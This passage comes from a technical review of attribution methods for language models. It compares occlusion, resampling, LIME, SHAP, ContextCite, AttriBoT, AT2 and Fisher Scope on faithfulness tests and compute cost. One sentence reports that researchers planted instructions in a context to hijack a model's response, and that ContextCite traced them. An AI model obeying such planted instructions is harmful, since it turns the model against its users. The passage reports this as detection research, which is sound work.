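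The soft test also has a weakness that affects both HETA and Noiser. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that the scale and density of attribution scores can influence such evaluations. For example, two methods might rank ten tokens identically and both give the top token 1.0, but the first gives each of the others 0.1 and the second gives them 0.9. If the scores set how much of each vector to blank, the test blanks 19% of the prompt for the first method and 91% for the second. The prediction will move further for the second method despite the identical rankings. A fair comparison has to blank the same total amount for every method.

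Ghasemi Madani and colleagues added a test that doesn't involve noise. They gave a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, only the half of each prompt's words that a method ranked highest and asked it to complete the sentence. The model recovered the right answer in 51% of cases with the words chosen by occlusion, 45% with Noiser's, 39% with LIME's and 22% with gradient SHAP's. Occlusion beat Noiser on five of the six models and also needed the fewest words to preserve the answer. Noiser led only on a second measure, which also rewards a method for putting more of its total score on the chosen words.

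This test measures whether the words are informative to the judge, which may use them differently from the model under study. A large model can answer "basketball" from "LeBron James" alone, even if the smaller model relied on the word "sport". Still, the reversal suggests that Noiser's large lead on the soft test depends partly on how that test damages the input.

### Resampling against occlusion, LIME and SHAP

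Few studies from 2026 compare resampling with these three methods on the same autoregressive model. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* comes closest. Its score mostly matched or beat occlusion, LIME, ReAGent and two gradient methods, one of them a version of SHAP. The tests covered comprehensiveness, sufficiency, a removal curve and infidelity, which measures how well the scores predict the effects of random changes.

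The evidence is limited. The comparison used only seven prompts, none of the six models had more than 1.7 billion parameters, and the paper plots the results without listing the numbers. ReAGent didn't run on the Llama model. The researchers computed the removal curve by replacing tokens instead of deleting them, which may favour a method based on replacement. The results of ReAGent and LIME also depend on settings that the researchers had to choose.

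*LIME-LLM* reports a larger comparison, but it uses text classifiers. The method beat both LIME and PartitionSHAP, with an ROC-AUC 34% to 135% higher than LIME's. Random scores have an ROC-AUC of 0.5 and the maximum is 1, so a 135% gain is possible only if LIME started below 0.43, which is worse than chance. On sentiment, LIME-LLM reached 0.681, which puts LIME at about 0.51, close to chance. The test therefore shows that fluent replacements helped where standard LIME had failed completely, but it provides little evidence about cases where LIME already works.

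*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP, LIME, occlusion and two gradient-based methods on a model that isn't autoregressive. The methods shared more of their top 20 tokens on clearly defined diseases, where the model was accurate, than on a vague general category. Low agreement is therefore useful for spotting doubtful predictions, but methods can agree and all be wrong.

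The CMI methods don't fill the gap, because RISE matched occlusion exactly in one test and SEQ2CAUSE beat Shapley sampling under a definition of a true link that favoured it.

### The methods side by side

In the table below, "two copies" means two units that carry the same information, and "two halves" means two units that change the target only together. The entries for gradients, HETA and Noiser come from their formulas because the tests above didn't measure these cases.

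| Method family | What replaces a unit | What it measures | Two copies | Two halves | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Nothing, or a filler token | Change in the target with all other units present | Both near zero | Full effect for each | Probabilities, or text and a similarity measure |
| Context length probing | Nothing; all earlier text goes too | KL divergence from the full-context prediction | All credit to the nearer copy | All credit to the farther half | Full next-token distribution |
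| LIME and relatives | Gaps, filler or fluent text, in many units at once | Slope of a fitted line | Equal scores that depend on the weights | Equal scores that depend on the weights | Same as occlusion |
| SHAP | Filler or sampled values, in many units at once | Average change over all orders | Half the effect each | Half the effect each | Same as occlusion |
| Resampling one unit | Draws from a language model | Change from the average prediction | Both near zero | Large, unless the context restores the original | Probabilities and a sampler |
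| CMI given all other units | Every candidate, or a sample, weighted by probability | Expected KL divergence | Both zero if the copies are exact | High for each, if neither is predictable | Probabilities of the target and the candidates |
| Regenerating later text | A different unit and a new continuation | Change in the final outcome | Both near zero | Large for each, unless the model writes the missing half again | Ability to continue a partial response |
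| Gradients | Nothing; the vector changes slightly | Slope of the output | Can be near zero for both | Depends on the current values | Model weights |
| HETA | A mask token, for one of its terms | Attention, curvature and KL divergence combined | Probably low for both | Unclear, because its two definitions of curvature differ | Model weights |
| Noiser | Nothing; noise in the unit's vector | Drop in the predicted token's probability | Probably low for both | Probably high for each | Token vectors and probabilities |

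## What does resampling cost on long contexts?

Most of the methods compared above run the model on many altered copies of the context. Resampling n units one at a time, with N substitutes for each, takes nN runs. For a text of 1,000 tokens, resampling each token with 64 substitutes takes 64,000 runs. Splitting the same text into 40 sentences and resampling those instead reduces this to 2,560.

| Method | Runs | 1,000 tokens | 40 sentences |
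|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | n | 1,000 | 40 |
| Resampling, 64 draws | n × N | 64,000 | 2,560 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | About 10³⁰¹ | About 1.1 trillion |
| LIME, sampled SHAP | Chosen by the user | Chosen by the user | Chosen by the user |

Occlusion and resampling also need one run on the original text. Sampled SHAP takes about n runs for each random ordering of the units, so 64 orderings take about as many runs as resampling.

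Counting runs understates the computation needed for long texts, because each run also takes longer. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses the common approximation that a model with P parameters needs about 2P arithmetic operations per token. Resampling the 40 sentences makes the model process about 2.56 million tokens. A text 100 times as long, with 4,000 sentences, needs 256,000 runs of 100,000 tokens each. That is 25.6 billion tokens, so the approximation gives 10,000 times as much computation. The real increase is larger, because the approximation leaves out the part of the attention computation that grows with the square of the length.

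### Larger units

Scoring sentences instead of tokens cuts the number of runs by a factor of 25, but the scores no longer show which word in a sentence mattered. Substitutes also take longer to generate. A single run on the original text returns a next-token distribution at every position, so a left-to-right sampler can draw candidates for all 1,000 tokens from it. For sentences, the sampler has to generate each substitute one token at a time, although 2,560 sentences of 25 tokens add only 64,000 tokens of computation.

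An analyst can recover some of the lost detail by working in two stages, as MExGen does. In AttriBoT's version, the analyst first removes paragraphs one at a time, joins the highest-scoring ones into a shorter context, and then removes sentences from that context one at a time. Suppose the 40 sentences form ten paragraphs of four, and the analyst keeps two paragraphs. The first stage takes ten runs on 36 sentences each, and the second takes eight runs on seven sentences each. The model processes 416 sentences in total, while ordinary occlusion would require 1,560, or 3.75 times as many.

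This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. The method is less reliable when paragraphs are redundant, because the first stage may discard both copies of a fact. If it keeps only one copy, that sentence gets full credit in the second stage, although its score in the complete text would be zero.

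### Shared prefixes and a limited lag

A transformer computes vectors called keys and values at every position, and these depend only on the text up to that point. Two prompts that begin the same way therefore have the same keys and values for the shared part, which a program can store and reuse. When the analyst changes the twentieth of 40 sentences, the model has to process only the text from that sentence on.

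Caching halves the arithmetic, averaged over all positions. Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6 for occlusion. The scores stayed the same apart from small rounding differences, so a cache is worth using wherever the software allows it. Resampling benefits in the same way because all 64 substitutes for a unit follow the same text. For the 1,000 tokens, caching reduces the number of tokens processed from 64 million to 32 million.

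Caching saves far more if the analyst scores only recent units. Scoring only the last 100 tokens takes 6,400 runs, each of which processes about 50 tokens on average. The total is about 320,000 tokens, 1/200 of the total for the full text without a cache. A lag limit saves little with TRACE's staircase of altered logs, which already scores all pairs of events together.

A cutoff excludes any influence from text before it. In the artificial sequences that Math and Lienhart used, an event could depend only on the six before it, so a lag of six would lose no direct links. But chatbot prompts often begin with instructions that apply to everything after them, and a short lag would miss these. One check takes only two runs of the model and compares its prediction from the full context with its prediction from the recent part alone. A large KL divergence between the two shows that the lag is too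 short, while a small one shows only that the older text adds little to the recent text, as with context length probing.

### Many removals at once

ContextCite fits its Lasso regression to runs that each remove about half the sentences at random, instead of testing sentences one by one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a result from statistics that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k log n, where n is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter. For the same k, going from 98 sentences to about 9,600 only doubles the number of runs needed.

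A sentence counted as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a generated statement by a factor of at least two. In 95% of cases, a statement in a news summary had at most 11 relevant source sentences, and a statement in an answer to a search question had at most six, even though some source articles had hundreds of sentences. These counts may be too low, because removing one sentence may have little effect if another states the same fact.

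With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and a text-similarity score on three datasets. In one dataset, the average context had 166 sentences, so leave-one-out needed about five times as many runs. More runs, up to 256, improved ContextCite's results further. Fitting the regression with KernelSHAP's weights instead of equal ones gave worse results, especially with few runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in the context meant to take over the response, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

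The analyst can reuse the same runs to score another statement in the response, which takes only another regression. Caching shared prefixes saves little computation, however, because when sentences are removed at random, the first missing one comes after only one intact sentence on average.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that 32 runs take 32 times as much computation as generating the response. The running time probably increases by less than that, because a model writes a response one token at a time but can score an existing response in one parallel pass.

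Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the regression to fit poorly when many sentences contain the same information. They suggest holding out a few random removals and checking whether the fitted scores predict their effects. This is worth the extra runs, since nothing else in the output shows that the fit is poor.

### A smaller model as a stand-in

AttriBoT reduces computation most by using a smaller model to compute the scores. The large model writes the response, and the small one estimates how probable that response is with and without each sentence of the context. On HotpotQA, occlusion scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model. Scores from a 1-billion-parameter model still correlated at 0.88, and each run of that model needs about a seventieth of the arithmetic that the largest model needs.

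To regain accuracy, the analyst can use the small model to select the most promising sentences, then rescore those with the large model. Selecting ten sentences per question with the 8-billion-parameter model captured 85% of the sentences that scored unusually high under the large model. Small models from a different family also worked, but somewhat less well.

Combining the tricks made occlusion more than 300 times faster. The HotpotQA contexts average 41 sentences and 1,249 tokens, about the size of the example here. The large model took 18 GPU-seconds to answer each question. At the fastest settings, scoring a response took about a thirtieth as long as generating it.

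The reported loss at a 300-fold speedup is a 10% drop in mean average precision, which here measures how near the top of the ranking the sentences that people marked as important come. But the fast methods agreed less well with the large model's own scores, which are what an analyst of that model wants. A small model can probably find the sentence that contains the answer whether or not the large model used it. If the large model had learned the answer in training, its output may not have depended on the context, while the output of a small model that hadn't learned it would depend on the context heavily.

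All these measurements are for deletion. Caching will also work for sampled substitutes, but nobody has shown that small and large models respond to substitutes as similarly as they do to deletion.

### Attention and gradients

Cohen-Wang and colleagues move most of the cost to a training stage that happens once per model. Their method, AT2, is the one that roughly matches per-prompt removals by learning a coefficient for each attention head:

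score of unit i = Σ θ_h · (attention from head h to unit i)

Learning the coefficients took 32 random removals on each of 2,000 examples, or 64,000 runs, the same number as resampling every token of one 1,000-token text. Afterwards, scoring a new response takes less than half as long as a single run of the model, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. After about 2,000 prompts, the total compute, including training, is less than that of doing 32 fresh runs per prompt.

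Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as ones learned from the target task, and coefficients learned on tokens also worked for sentences. AT2 is trained to predict the effects of hiding tokens from attention, so its scores have the same problems as that kind of removal. In principle, an analyst could train it on the effects of sampled substitutes instead.

Gradient methods need no training. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) scores all tokens with one backward pass, which computes how the output would respond to a tiny change in each token's vector. In one example, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass took 0.069 seconds. At that speed, 64,000 forward passes in a row would take 74 minutes.

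Their Fisher Scope is the closest substitute for a KL score. KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing changes, so its slope there is zero, and an ordinary gradient would give every token a score of zero. The method therefore uses the curvature. For a small change δ in token t's vector,

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ J_tᵀ F J_t δ

J_t describes how the network's final vector responds to the token's vector, and F describes how the prediction responds to the final vector. F can be computed from the output probabilities, so it needs no extra passes. Fisher Scope finds the direction u₁ in which the prediction is most sensitive and scores the token by the length of u₁ᵀJ_t. Using 256 directions instead of one improved the results only slightly and took 256 backward passes.

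The researchers tested six models with one to four billion parameters on two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating German into English. They replaced the top-ranked tokens with zeros and measured the drop in the correct token's log-probability. On the passages, with the smallest Llama model, Fisher Scope scored 1.32, compared with 1.28 for the best older gradient method and 0.26 for a random order. The best new score was significantly better than the best older one in 10 of 12 comparisons, and Integrated Gradients scored highest in one. Most of the gains are small, and the tests didn't include occlusion or resampling.

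Fisher Scope also measures something different from CMI. CMI weights real substitutes by their probability, while Fisher Scope treats tiny changes in all directions alike, although almost none of them turn one token into another. Its score also leaves out how sensitive the prediction is along u₁, so it can rank the tokens behind one prediction but can't be used to compare how much different predictions depend on their contexts.

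### How much can a masked run reveal?

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, ask how few runs any masking method could manage with. They treat the explanation as a message and each masked run as one use of a noisy channel. Picking out which k of n units matter takes log₂ C(n, k) bits, where C(n, k) is the number of possible choices. If the masked outputs follow a sum of unit scores plus random noise, a run supplies at most

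½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

bits. If the message is longer than all the runs together can carry, no method can reliably recover it, however clever its regression.

Suppose the signal and noise variances are equal, so that each run supplies at most half a bit:

| What the analyst wants to know | 40 sentences | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Which three units matter | 13.3 bits, at least 27 runs | 27.3 bits, at least 55 runs |
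| Every unit's score, on a scale of 16 levels | 160 bits, at least 320 runs | 4,000 bits, at least 8,000 runs |

In principle, finding a few important units in a long text therefore takes far fewer runs than measuring every unit. Actual methods need more runs than the limit. In a simulation with 12 units, two of which mattered, an exhaustive search succeeded close to the limit, Lasso needed more runs, and ordinary least squares needed the most. In a 300-run test on a photograph, the explanation got worse as the number of image regions approached 300. For text, Karakaya and Ercetin only argue that splitting words into more tokens should have the same effect.

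The limit is hard to apply to a particular prompt because the noise level is unknown. A language model returns the same log-probabilities each time it scores the same masked prompt, apart from rounding, so the "noise" is mostly error from assuming that effects add up when they don't. Karakaya and Ercetin treat this error as random, which is a convenient assumption. Their printed proof also drops a positive term where doing so doesn't preserve the inequality, but the term is zero for any analyst who doesn't already know the answer, so the bound still holds.

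Sampled substitutes add random noise. According to the formula, with equal variances, averaging one mask over 64 draws supplies at most 3 bits, while 64 different masks with one draw each can supply up to 32. An analyst who combines resampling with a regression should therefore draw new substitutes for every mask instead of repeating masks.

### When the provider returns less

AT2 and Jacobian Scopes need access to the model's internals, which users of commercial interfaces don't have. Occlusion, resampling and ContextCite need only the probability of the original response after each change to the prompt. Some interfaces report log-probabilities only for tokens the model has just written, so they can't provide this probability if the model writes something else after a change. One workaround is to ask for a one-token answer, such as "yes" or a letter, and read its probability from the list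 of likely first tokens.

If the answer drops off the list, its probability is at most that of the last token listed. For example, if the answer's probability was 0.9 and the last token listed now has probability 0.01, the answer's log-probability has fallen by at least 4.5 nats. For KL divergence, the analyst can merge all tokens that aren't on both lists into one category. Merging never raises the divergence, so the result is a lower bound, but it can be far below the true value. In the earlier example, the probabilities of codes A, B and C changed from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). An interface that returns the top two would list A and B, then A and C. Only A is on both lists, so B and C are merged, and the computed divergence is zero instead of 0.069 nats.

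If the model returns only text, the analyst has to estimate probabilities by counting answers. Detecting a change in an answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.4 at about two standard errors takes 200 responses to each version of the prompt. Occlusion on 40 sentences then takes 8,200 responses, including 200 for the original prompt. Resampling takes no more than that, because each of the 200 responses can use a new substitute, and the share that give a particular answer still estimates its average probability across substitutes. CMI takes many more responses because it needs a separate distribution for every substitute. With 64 substitutes per sentence and 200 responses to each, the total is 512,000.

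For longer replies, the analyst can compare meanings instead of counting exact answers. The energy distance described earlier uses 40 responses per version of the prompt, so testing one near-synonym for each token in a 1,000-token prompt takes about 40,000 responses.

Using an open model as the stand-in can reduce these numbers. The open model scores the commercial model's response with and without each sentence, and the analyst then tests only the five top-ranked sentences on the commercial model. This takes 1,200 responses instead of 8,200, but the analyst may miss a sentence that the commercial model relied on if the open model ranked it sixth or lower.
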